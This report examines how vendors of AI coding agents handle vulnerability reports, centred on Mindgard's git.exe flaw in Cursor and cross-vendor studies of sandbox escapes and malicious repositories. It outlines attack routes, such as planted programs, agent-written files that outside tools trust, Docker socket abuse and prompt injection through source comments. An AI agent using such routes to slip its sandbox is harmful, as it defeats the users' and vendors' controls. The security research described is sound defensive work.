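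A flaw can get a CVE and a public advisory even when automatic updates have already delivered the fix. Claude Code normally updates itself, but a flaw that let it write files outside the project still received both. In the advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026), Anthropic says that users on automatic updates have already received the fix and advises others to update. Automatic updates are the best argument against a separate warning because they leave fewer people who need to act, but a vendor can still warn those who remain.

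Many organisations pin their tools, meaning they keep each one at a chosen version. In GitHub Actions, the workflow file can name an exact version, which stays in use until someone edits the file. Pinning protects the organisation from malicious updates but also keeps out security fixes. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned vulnerable versions of the agents he attacked. A CVE would give their security teams a reason to change the file, and scanners that read workflow files could help them find it.

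An update also doesn't secure an access key that leaked before the fix. The key's owner has to replace it, and needs to know about the flaw to do so. This applies even to hosted services, where the vendor can repair the product for everyone at once. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's own infrastructure, for example, but Guan advises people who use it to check whether issues they had already assigned to it contained hidden text.

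The CVE Program allows CVEs for hosted services and has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. It recommends public disclosure and a CVE whenever people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk. The decision for a hosted agent should therefore depend on whether customers need to replace keys or look for signs of theft, even if they have no update to install.

Another possible reason is that security teams already have too many CVEs to deal with. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who has joined Anthropic as head of vulnerability disclosure, said at the security conference DEF CON that "Not all vulnerabilities matter" (Cybersecurity Dive). This is a weak reason not to give a CVE to a flaw that the vendor itself has rated 9.4, though it is a good reason to help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. In guidance for CNAs that use language models to find flaws, the CVE Program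 says every public disclosure that meets its criteria should receive a CVE, whatever its severity.

Copied example workflows are harder to deal with. If a developer copies a vendor's example that gives the agent broader permissions than it needs, the copy keeps those permissions even after the vendor corrects the original. Even the newest version of the agent may then have access to secrets it should not have. According to eSecurity Planet, organisations with default configurations similar to those in the August attacks could remain at risk after the vendors released their mitigations.

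Scanners mainly compare version numbers, so they will not find these copies from a CVE alone. The CVE record or advisory also has to describe the dangerous configuration, as the CVE Program's guidance recommends. For Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic could have told maintainers to check whether strangers' pull requests could start the workflow and which secrets the workflow could access.

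## What can a researcher do when a vendor rejects or ignores a report?

A researcher who gets no useful answer from a vendor can keep asking, bring in a third party or publish. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, did all three after it found a flaw in Cursor's code editor in December 2025. Its report stalled for months, although nobody disputed the technical facts.

### Seven months without an answer

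When Cursor opened a project on Windows, it looked for the version control program Git in several places, including the project folder. If that folder contained a file named git.exe, Cursor ran it with the user's permissions and kept running it for as long as the project stayed open. An attacker only had to publish a repository containing such a file and wait for a developer to open it. Mindgard demonstrated the flaw with a renamed copy of Windows Calculator.

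This was an ordinary flaw in an AI product, an untrusted search path (CWE-426), which is a type of weakness much older than coding agents. The attack didn't involve a language model and, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, needed neither prompt injection nor an agent. The arguments about whether a model can distinguish instructions from data therefore don't apply.

Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) gives this timeline:

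- **15 December 2025:** Mindgard emailed its report to the address in Cursor's security contact file. Three days later it asked for confirmation.
- **13 January 2026:** Mindgard asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor.
- **15 January:** Cursor's chief information security officer replied that an automated invitation to the company's private HackerOne programme had failed. Mindgard received a new invitation and submitted the report again.
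- **16 January:** The report closed as Informative and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report the same day.
- **20 January:** HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the report.
- **16 February to 1 April:** Mindgard asked for an update three times and wrote to the security chief once. Cursor did not reply.
- **1 June:** Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish.
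- **14 July:** Mindgard published the details.

Mindgard does not say who closed the report on 16 January. HackerOne's staff may have closed it, because HackerOne did not confirm delivery to Cursor until four days later.

Cursor promises to acknowledge reports within five business days, and its process worked for other researchers. On 13 February, it published an advisory for a different Git-related flaw, which the security company Novee had reported. Three days later, Mindgard asked about its own report and heard nothing. The failed invitation explains the first month of delay but not the nearly six months after HackerOne delivered the report.

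### Did Cursor fix the flaw?

In Cursor's first public reply, a spokesperson told Dark Reading that the company was "addressing this", according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* (2026). On 15 July, the company posted a longer statement, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), in which it called the report out of scope for the bounty programme and apologised for the slow communication, but did not promise to change the product. Two days later VulnCheck, acting as a CNA, published CVE-2026-63093.

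Cursor released a fix, but accounts of its date conflict. Press reports quoted a spokesperson saying the company had addressed the issue on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, also describes a quiet patch just before the disclosure. Cursor did not confirm a fix in its own statement until it updated that statement in August. The editor now finds Git through a checked absolute path and rejects any copy in the project folder. Cursor tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later but does not say which version was the first safe one.

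Mindgard also had not shown that users of the current version were still at risk when it published in July. It wrote that the flaw remained in the latest version it had tested, but that was version 3.2.16, tested on 30 April, and Cursor had reached version 3.11 by 10 July. Its post also gives two different counts of the versions Cursor had released in the meantime, "more than 70" and "197+".

The uncertainty extends to which versions the CVE covers. The official record, VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), lists only version 3.2.16 as affected, while VulnCheck's own advisory also includes all earlier versions. A scanner that relies on the official record could miss an installation of an earlier version. Neither document covers the versions between 3.2.16 and the fix.

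In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)* (2026), a post on Cursor's forum, a customer said their security team had suspended use of Cursor and would not accept press articles as proof of a fix. The customer's own tests suggested that a recent build no longer ran the planted file, but the 15 July statement recommended only a setting. Cursor's staff later confirmed in the thread that the search for Git had changed, and called the criticism of their communication "fair feedback".

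### Cursor's shared responsibility argument

Cursor says it operates under a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which repositories, prompts, MCP servers and tools to bring into their environment, and Cursor provides controls to help them. Its bounty programme generally excludes attacks that depend on malicious content already being in that environment. Cursor added that the risk was narrow because it affected only Windows and required a file with a specific name in a specific folder.

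Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) that customers can be responsible only for decisions the software lets them see. Developers open unfamiliar repositories to inspect them, and Cursor gave no sign that opening a folder would run a program from it.

The attacker chose the file's name and location, so neither was an obstacle. The restriction to Windows reduced the number of people at risk but not the harm to each.

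A better argument for Cursor, which also helped Anthropic over GhostApproval, is that developers often end up running the code they open anyway. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reported that a member of the VS Code team made a similar point about other attacks. He said that a modern editor has to run code from the folder to provide features such as autocompletion and testing, and that users can decline to trust the folder, which assumes that the editor asks them.

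#### The default setting of Workspace Trust

VS Code does prompt users to decide whether they trust a new folder. Its Workspace Trust feature, which Microsoft added in 2021, is on by default, according to How-To Geek. Users who do not trust the folder can browse it in Restricted Mode, which disables features that could run the folder's code. The VS Code team first tried an unobtrusive notification, then chose a large dialog that users could not overlook (Visual Studio Code, 2021).

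Cursor is a fork of VS Code but ships with Workspace Trust off. Cursor says on its security page that restricted mode "breaks AI features" and advises people to open untrusted repositories in a basic text editor. Its *Security and Privacy Hardening* recommends restricted mode for "truly untrusted trees, not day-to-day repos". These pages support the company's position because they document the risk of opening untrusted folders. But a developer who opened a folder in Cursor without reading them had no protection and no reason to expect a problem.

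Cursor could also have chosen a different setting. Its own command-line agent asks users whether they trust a folder, as a user noted in *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, and the code editor Zed does not trust new projects by default. Cursor had known about the issue for years. According to Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch*, in November 2023 someone reported a similar way to run code from a project, and a maintainer replied that users could turn on Workspace Trust.

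Workspace Trust might not have stopped the git.exe attack. Neither company published a test, and the outcome depends on whether Cursor looked for Git before or after it checked the folder's trust status. Cyber Security News' *Critical Cursor 0-day Vulnerability Enables Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks* (2026) reports that another editor, Trae, kept searching an untrusted folder for git.exe with Workspace Trust on. This is weak evidence, since searching for a file doesn't mean running it, but it is a good reason to test the control before recommending it.

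#### What other developer tools did

Mindgard listed several tools whose makers had accepted responsibility for fixing the same weakness, including GitPython and Git LFS. The closest precedent is CVE-2020-26233 in Git Credential Manager Core, a program that stores login details for Git. The program could run a git.exe file from a malicious repository while the user was cloning it. The maintainers fixed the flaw even though the user had chosen the repository.

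Git's own developers took the same approach in November 2026. In *Git security vulnerabilities announced*, Newren (2026) said updates to Git would address six flaws. The Hacker News' *Git Patches Flaw That Lets Malicious Repositories Execute Code During Recursive Clones* (2026) describes one of them, CVE-2026-111760.

Cursor has not applied its argument consistently. In 2025, a file in a malicious repository could start an attacker's server as soon as a user opened the project, and this flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-64109 and a score of 8.8. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that Cursor's command-line agent could run a repository's setup command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Cursor fixed this in three days and then closed the report as Informative (Mascellino, 2026, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*). One of Cursor's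 reasons was that the user had to clone or open an attacker's repository, which was also true of the 2025 flaw.

Mindgard has the better argument about the git.exe flaw. Vendors can reasonably share a risk with users when the users get something in return. For example, an agent that can run shell commands is more dangerous than one that can't, but also more useful. But users gained nothing from Cursor looking for Git inside a stranger's project, and Cursor fixed the flaw without removing a feature.

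Cursor may still have been entitled to withhold a bounty. In a case that Askar describes, Microsoft fixed a flaw that let an untrusted folder run code in VS Code but ruled it ineligible for a reward.

### How the flaw scored 8.8

VulnCheck's record gives the flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8, based on eight ratings, together called a vector. An attacker can reach the flaw over a network (AV:N), and the attack is simple (AC:L) and requires no privileges (PR:N), but a user has to take some action (UI:R). The flaw affects only resources managed by the same security authority (S:U). The impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is rated high, which CVSS represents as 0.56 for each.

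The formula has two parts:

1. Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87
2. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The last four numbers in the second line reflect that the attack comes over the network, is simple, needs no privileges and requires the user to act. The two parts add up to 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, 8.8. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-63093* lists the same two parts as 5.9 and 2.8.

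Changing one input can move the flaw into a different severity class:

| Attack vector | User interaction | Exploitability | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Required | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Network | None | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Local | Required | 1.83 | 7.8 | High |

VulnCheck wrote that the program runs "without any user interaction", but marked interaction as required in its CVSS vector. The description refers to what happens after the developer opens the repository. CVSS counts opening it as user interaction, so 8.8 is easier to defend than 9.8. CVSS 4.0 has an intermediate value, "passive", for ordinary actions like this. VulnCheck used that value in its 4.0 score, which came to 8.7.

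The lower score of 7.8 is also defensible, because the CVSS 3.1 specification lists tricking someone into opening a malicious document as an example of a local attack, and opening a malicious repository is similar. But these scores can't settle the dispute over responsibility, because an assessor calculates them only after deciding that the flaw is a vulnerability.

### Third parties and deadlines

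A bounty platform is usually the easiest third party to involve. HackerOne reopened Mindgard's closed report of a reproducible flaw in Cursor within a day. It contacted Cursor again in March but had no progress to report. Vendors are the platform's customers, and it cannot order them to fix a product.

A deadline puts more pressure on the vendor. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days. In 2025, the team also began to announce the vendor, product and deadline about a week after each report, without technical details.

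A fixed deadline prevents arguments between the researcher and the vendor about how long to wait before publishing. It can also force the researcher to publish before a difficult fix is ready, or lead the vendor to rush one. Neither risk was much of a concern with Cursor, because other tools had already solved the problem the same way Cursor eventually did.

A researcher can ask a coordinator to take over contact with the vendor. CERT/CC does this, particularly when a vendor does not respond or a flaw affects many products. It normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report, even without a fix. Mindgard's timeline does not mention a coordinator. A coordinator would have had no more legal power over Cursor than HackerOne did, but coordinators do not work for the vendor and can publish their own warnings.

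HackerOne's disclosure guidelines have long included a last resort for finders who have gone 180 days without a timeline from the vendor. The table applies these three norms to Mindgard's case, counting the first two from Mindgard's original email and the third from its HackerOne submission.

| Norm | Time allowed | Date it would have reached |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | 29 January 2026 |
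| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 15 March 2026 |
| HackerOne's last resort | 180 days | 14 July 2026 |

Mindgard published on the last of these dates, 211 days after its first email, which is longer than researchers usually wait. It probably followed HackerOne's rule, although it wrote in its timeline only that the platform provided "disclosure guidance".

Another CNA can assign a CVE once the flaw is public. VulnCheck reserved one the day after Mindgard's post and published the record two days later, so security teams could track the flaw without waiting for Cursor. A CVE does not fix the flaw, and an outside CNA may know little about which versions are safe, as the incomplete version list in this case showed.

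### Can a vendor that denies a flaw expect secrecy?

Researchers keep a report private so that the vendor can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. That reason no longer applies if the vendor says there is nothing to fix. A vendor that considers the behaviour harmless enough to leave alone can hardly object that telling customers about it is too dangerous.

The vendor might reply that a flaw can be out of scope and still harmful. Cursor could consistently say that customers must protect themselves from malicious repositories and that publishing an easy method of attack would make this harder. But customers can protect themselves only if they know what to look for, so this reasoning supports warning them more than it supports staying silent.

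A researcher who joins a private bounty programme usually accepts its rules on publication, which may require secrecy even after the vendor rejects a report. Breaking those rules could mean losing access to the programme or breaching a contract. But the rules do not give the vendor a good reason to enforce silence about something it has decided not to fix.

It is fair to give the vendor one last chance to reconsider before publishing. Cursor reversed its rejection of the DuneSlide reports after researchers went directly to its security staff, and OX Security contacted Anthropic about three months before publishing its work on MCP. A researcher can send the vendor a draft and the planned publication date, and retest the latest version. Mindgard's timeline lists a notice to HackerOne in June but no final message to Cursor. Retesting might have revealed the fix that Cursor says it made on 13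 July.

Mindgard called full disclosure "the nuclear option". Its main danger is that attackers can use the details before users have a fix, and this attack was simple enough to copy from a one-sentence description. But a vaguer warning would have been almost useless, because users had to know the file's name to search for it or block it with the Windows rules that Mindgard recommended.

On 4 June, the security company Cymulate had already published details of the same type of weakness in other coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex desktop app. An attacker who read them could easily have tried the same file in Cursor's editor. By July, Mindgard's silence would have protected users less than it had in December, and publishing was a reasonable decision.

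It is harder to say whether publication caused the fix. If the 13 July date is right, the patch came before publication, but HackerOne had known for six weeks that Mindgard planned to publish. The timing suggests that the prospect of publicity helped, but does not prove it, because Cursor has not said when its engineers began work.

### Michael Bargury's case for publishing prompt injections

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, goes further and argues that researchers should share successful prompt injections openly as a matter of course. He makes the case in mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an essay on his website. His argument runs as follows:

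1. Private disclosure makes sense when the vendor can repair the flaw.
2. Nobody can repair prompt injection. If a vendor blocks one prompt, researchers often find another the same day.
3. Announcing a "fix" therefore gives users a false sense of safety.
4. Users need vivid examples to judge how much risk they accept in return for a more powerful agent.

Bargury compares injections to malware. Researchers who find a new malicious program share its hash, a short code that identifies the file, so that others can block it. They do not report the program privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows.

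His case also has a weakness, because publishing a prompt injection in full helps attackers more directly than sharing a malware hash does. A hash lets defenders recognise malware without giving anyone a working copy, but the text of an injection is the attack itself. Hashing that text would be of little use, since changing one word produces a different hash.

The second step is also too broad for coding agents. Even if a model still follows hostile text, a vendor can often close the route an attack uses, as GitHub did with the image service in Copilot Chat. If a researcher publishes before the vendor closes the route, users face a danger that a short delay could have prevented.

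Bargury allows for some of these cases by accepting private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, as opposed to a particular prompt. That exception is large, because many reports about coding agents combine a hostile prompt with a missing or faulty check. His rule is most useful for the remaining reports, such as those about another prompt that persuades a model to ignore its instructions but exposes no new weakness in the host. Keeping each of those secret for 90 days would take researchers a lot of effort and protect hardly anyone.

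For a mixed report, the finder can tell users early that an agent may leak data when it reads untrusted pages, but keep the exact text and the route private until the vendor has had time to act.

### When one flaw affects several vendors

Deadlines become harder to manage when several companies have the same flaw, because publishing about one product can expose users of the others. In the Cymulate research, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, reported that four coding agents on Windows ran programs planted in a project folder. The vendors' answers differed widely:

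| Product | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's response | Fix by 4 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Early January | Google accepted the report as valid | None |
| Cursor's command-line agent | 10 February | Cursor closed it as Informative | None |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 11 February | GitHub paid a bounty but lowered the severity to low | None, and no date promised |
| Codex desktop app | 2 March | OpenAI closed it as Not Applicable | None |

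These answers weaken Mindgard's claim that the industry had already settled who is responsible. Makers of older developer tools had settled it, but two makers of coding agents rejected the reports and the other two had not fixed their products.

The reasons for rejection were not strong. OpenAI said that an attacker who could replace git.exe remotely would already have access to the system, but the attacker in the report only had to add a file to a repository. Cursor said that reports requiring a malicious program "lack an attack vector", but an injected instruction could make its agent create the program itself.

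Copilot CLI also ran the planted file before it showed its trust prompt. GitHub's rule that cloning a repository is an act of trust does not explain this well, because Copilot CLI was still going to ask whether the user trusted the folder.

When Kalendarov and colleagues published, they had given Google five months but OpenAI only three. A single publication date is simpler for users than a series of announcements, but it gives the vendor notified last the least time. The date also has to suit companies that disagree about whether there is anything to fix. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covered eight flaws across seven coding agents, and four remained unpatched at publication. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber's *CVE-2026-35603* (2026) describes another weakness, shared by Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and praises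 Anthropic's response above the others'.

Someone who finds a flaw usually has to contact each company separately, because recipients do not share reports by default. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system that would let the finder write one report for all of them. They refined it with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including security researchers who tried it on real flaws they had found earlier.

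The finder first describes the kind of problem on the form, and the answers determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are required. The finder then receives a standard machine-readable report, which they can download or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of any "flaw", which Longpre and colleagues define as a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Someone who finds a prompt injection can therefore report it without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability. FLARE-AI also accepts anonymous reports, which only three of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allowed.

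The proposal would have solved only part of Mindgard's problem. If a copy of the report had gone to CERT/CC on the first day, an outside organisation would have known about the flaw while Cursor's invitation system was broken. But a better form cannot make a vendor answer, and Cursor had the complete report for almost six months. FLARE-AI also offers no way to publish a report that a vendor has ignored.

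### Legal protection for finders

Safe harbour from legal action matters most when a researcher and a vendor disagree, but it usually applies only to people who follow the vendor's rules, including those on publication. A researcher who publishes against the vendor's wishes may therefore lose the protection.

A safe harbour promise also binds only the company that makes it, so permission from the host's maker does not cover tests on another company's MCP server. The US Department of Justice told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research, but that policy does not prevent a company from suing.

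A researcher who can demonstrate a flaw on their own machine has good reason to stop there, because testing on other people's systems is riskier. Mindgard ran a harmless program in its own copy of Cursor, so it did not enter anyone else's system. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms, where permission matters much more.

### What EU law requires of vendors

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. The deadlines are short:

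- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident.

The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and any steps they can take. If it doesn't tell them in time, the national team may do so instead.

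These duties would not have required Cursor to answer Mindgard, even if they had applied in 2025. A researcher's demonstration does not count as active exploitation, and CISA's assessment in the CVE record lists only a proof of concept. A vendor without reliable evidence of real attacks can receive a convincing private report and have no duty under these rules to notify anyone.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to maintain a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address and deal with vulnerabilities without delay. After releasing a security update, they must normally publish a description of the flaw, its severity and how users can identify affected products. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for reports outside a bounty programme's scope. A vendor that fixed a flaw like the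 one in Cursor without publishing an advisory would then have to argue that an attacker could not exploit it, which is much harder than arguing that the user should not have opened the folder.

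## How often do vendors fix, dispute or ignore these reports?

No public register lists every flaw reported in coding agents, so any answer must rely on the cases researchers chose to publish. The most useful cases are those where one team sent similar reports to several vendors, because differences in the outcome then depend more on the vendor than on the flaw.

### The rejected reports missing from Takedown

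Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents in *Takedown*. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, and studied the agents' code where they could. They could run any command in five of the agents and steal files from anywhere on the machine in four, in both cases without the user's approval. They withheld the agents' names because vendors were still dealing with the reports.

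The paper lists 15 issues. Two had fixes and CVEs, three were duplicates (two according to the text), and the other ten were listed only as "Reported".

Lee and colleagues list two of 15 reports as fixed, or 13%, but the true share could be higher or lower. Ten reports were still open, and the vendor had already patched one of the duplicates, so the share could be higher. It could also be lower, because Lee and colleagues left out reports that vendors called intended behaviour and would not fix, and they don't say how many there were. If they omitted *k* reports, the share that vendors eventually fix lies between 3/(15 + *k*) and 15/(15 + *k*). With five omitted reports, that is 15% to 75%. Because of this omission, the list can't be used to calculate a rejection rate.

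Other parts of the paper suggest what may be missing from its list of 15 issues. Lee and colleagues write that all but one of the agents mishandled symbolic links leading out of the project, yet none of the 15 issues is about symbolic links. Three agents read files outside the project without asking, but the list includes this for only one of them. One of the other two also ran terminal commands without approval by default, and none of the 15 issues concerns that agent. Vendors may have called all of this intended behaviour, though the paper does not say so.

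According to Lee and colleagues, vendors rejected reports largely because the user starts the attack, for example by asking the agent to read a web page. The researchers reply that developers routinely search the web and clone repositories.

### Pillar's sandbox findings

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published on 20 July 2026, reports seven findings by Pillar Security about four products. In most of them, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that a program outside the sandbox later trusted.

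- **Cursor (three findings).** The agent could replace the project's Python program, which an editor extension then ran. It could also put Git settings in a folder that the sandbox rules did not recognise, or write an automation file in Claude Code's format, which Cursor also obeyed.
- **Codex CLI.** The host treated the command "git show" as harmless, although one of its options writes files.
- **Antigravity (two findings).** The macOS sandbox allowed everything it did not specifically forbid, which left a way out. The agent could also write a task file that the editor ran the next time the user opened the project.
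- **Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.** The agent could ask Docker Desktop, a program with wide access to the user's files, to make changes that the sandbox would have blocked.

Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, reported the Docker finding to three vendors, which makes it the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison. Cursor rated it high, fixed it and published an advisory. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was not intended and paid for the report, but marked it as informational and declined to assign a CVE because the user must explicitly allow access to Docker. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk. Cursor's users also had to turn on network access before the attack would work, so the need for a non-default setting does not explain why the vendors responded differently.

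The seven findings led to nine vendor decisions and five reported fixes, four by Cursor and one by OpenAI. Some press accounts were more favourable. Techzine wrote that the Docker issue had been resolved, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that three vendors had issued patches. But the four products come from only three companies, and one of them, Google, had not announced a fix. Pillar's summary probably caused some of the confusion, because it lists the Docker issue as fixed without naming the product.

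Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. It may have quietly fixed one of them, in which the agent planted a task file in the .vscode folder. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph's complaint on Google's developer forum, *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, Antigravity 2.1.1 treats that folder as sensitive, and in strict mode the agent must now ask before touching it. Google released this version on 22 June, four weeks before Pillar published its findings. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) does not mention the change or say which version was tested.

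### GitSpawn and the problem of duplicates

In September 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven agents, known together as GitSpawn. Half of the flaws had no patch at the time. Coding agents run Git to get information about a project, and Git's settings can make it run other programs. Several agents trusted these settings even when they came from a stranger's repository.

Hyrax gives the status of most of the flaws. The maintainers of Goose, an open-source agent, fixed their flaw, which received CVE-2026-72718 and a score of 7.0. OpenAI and Cursor also released patches. Alibaba accepted the report about its agent Qwen Code but had not fixed the flaw. Grok Build was also unpatched, and an earlier report about it, from 1 July, had been closed as Informative. The makers of Hermes Agent did not assess the report after six attempts to contact them through five channels, so VulnCheck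 assigned CVE-2026-71963.

Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, and in one case another researcher had reported the same flaw on the same day. Hyrax cites this as evidence of a design fault that many agents share, which is plausible. The duplication also means attackers could have found these flaws about as easily as the researchers did, so keeping the reports private offered limited protection.

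Duplicate reports make vendors' decisions harder to count. If three researchers report the same flaw, the vendor may appear to have made three decisions. A report labeled "duplicate" also can't be counted as accepted, because the label doesn't show whether the vendor accepted the first report.

### The record by report and vendor

The table shows how vendors responded to the main disclosures. Cases listed as unfixed were unfixed when the finders published or last updated their accounts, except for Cursor's git.exe flaw, which Cursor fixed around the time of publication. A dash means the disclosure did not cover the vendor or the vendor's response is not clear from the public accounts.

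| Report | Anthropic | Cursor | GitHub | Google | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEsaster | Warning in documentation | CVEs | CVE | — | — | CVEs for Roo Code and Zed |
| MCP launch commands (OX Security) | Expected behaviour | By design | Rejected | Known issue | — | Windsurf: CVE, no known fix |
| Comment and Control | Paid, no CVE | — | Informative, then paid, no CVE | Paid, no CVE | — | — |
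| GhostApproval | Rejected, but later versions warn users | Fixed in 34 days, CVE | — | Fixed in 85 days, CVE pending | — | Amazon: fixed in 83 days, CVE. Augment and Windsurf: no fix |
| DuneSlide | — | Rejected, then fixed in 42 days, two CVEs | — | — | — | — |
| SymJack | Out of scope | Duplicate | No reply | Rejected | False positive | xAI: no reply |
| Planted programs (Cymulate) | — | Informative, no fix | Paid as low severity, no fix | Accepted, no fix | Not Applicable, no fix | — |
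| git.exe in Cursor's editor | — | Out of scope, fixed after about seven months, CVE from VulnCheck | — | — | — | — |
| Copilot CLI in autopilot | — | — | Not a vulnerability | — | — | — |
| Docker (Pillar) | — | Fixed, advisory | — | Documented risk | Informational but paid, no CVE | — |
| Other sandbox findings (Pillar) | — | Three fixed, one with a CVE and one pending | — | Two downgraded, no fix announced | Fixed in 28 days, CVE pending | — |
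| GitSpawn | — | Fixed | — | — | Fixed | Goose: fixed, CVE. Qwen Code, Grok Build and Hermes Agent: no fix |

The disclosures that tested one type of weakness across several products allow a rough estimate of the fix rate. By publication, vendors had fixed three of six cases in GhostApproval, five of nine in Pillar's research, four of eight in GitSpawn and none of four in Cymulate's report, for a total of 12 of 27, or 44%. Adding the six vendors in SymJack, none of which had confirmed a full fix, lowers the rate to 36%. Because a single disclosure changes the rate by eight percentage points, the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "somewhat less than half".

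When vendors fix a flaw, they usually do so within three months. Besides the fixes in the table, Google took 52 days to repair a file-search tool in Antigravity, and OpenAI took 13 days to stop a project file from redirecting Codex to an attacker's settings. Cursor's times vary most. It fixed a pre-trust flaw in its command-line agent in three days, but a flaw in how it handled trusted commands took from August 2025 to January 2026, according to danusminimus's *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*. Including those in the table, eight of the ten fixes took less than 90 days. Flaws that vendors never fixed have no repair time, so they do not lengthen the average.

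### Does the same vendor treat similar flaws alike?

OpenAI mostly judges flaws by whether they affect Codex in its default configuration. The list of safe commands that included "git show" is on by default, and *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave that flaw a CVSS score of 8.6. The Docker attack needed an extra setting, and OpenAI declined to issue a CVE for it.

OpenAI gave a similar reason to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. According to the timeline in Zero Day Initiative (2026), OpenAI reproduced a flaw in April 2026 and a week later rejected it as out of scope for its bounty programme, which concerned payment and did not address whether users needed a fix. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it did not want a bounty and asked when a fix would arrive. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in "the default Codex product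 surface", and four days later the Zero Day Initiative gave notice that it would publish.

The default-configuration rule is defensible, since the CVE Program also distinguishes insecure defaults from well-documented changes that users make. But the rule does not explain OpenAI's answer to Cymulate, whose attack required only a planted program in a project folder. The settings flaw that Check Point Research reported in August 2025 (CVE-2025-61260, according to SecurityWeek) also began with a malicious project, and OpenAI had already fixed it.

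OpenAI also accepted reports of two flaws from the hacking contest Pwn2Own, both submitted on 2 June 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex handles configuration files. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes one in how it handles arguments to Git commands. Both attacks required the victim to open a malicious folder, much as Cymulate's did. OpenAI fixed both flaws, and both received CVEs. Contest entries have to work in front of the organisers, which may have made these reports harder to dismiss.

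Cursor accepts sandbox escapes much more readily than attacks that begin with a malicious repository. It fixed all four of Pillar's findings about its editor, one of which received CVE-2026-48124 and a score of 8.5 (Cohen, 2026, *The hook was already in the workspace*). But the distinction is not always clear. In the Python case, the agent changed a program inside the project and Cursor's extension ran it. Cymulate's attack on Cursor's command-line agent also ended with Cursor running a program from the project folder, and Cymulate argued that an injected instruction could make the agent create that program. Cursor fixed the Python flaw but closed Cymulate's report as Informative.

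Google's decisions on Antigravity are easier to reconcile, though its stated reasons do little to explain them. Google said one of the sandbox findings was difficult to exploit because the attacker needed social engineering or a repository the user trusted. In *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, Lisichkin (2026) describes triggering the file-search flaw with comments in a source file. That attack had the same requirement, but Google fixed the flaw and paid a bounty.

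The settings each attack required explain more. The file-search attack worked with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off, the strictest configuration available. *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026) acknowledges that the macOS sandbox escape needed Secure Mode off and commands set to run without approval, so a lower severity is reasonable. The task-file attack falls between the two because it got past Secure Mode but ran only after the user reopened the project.

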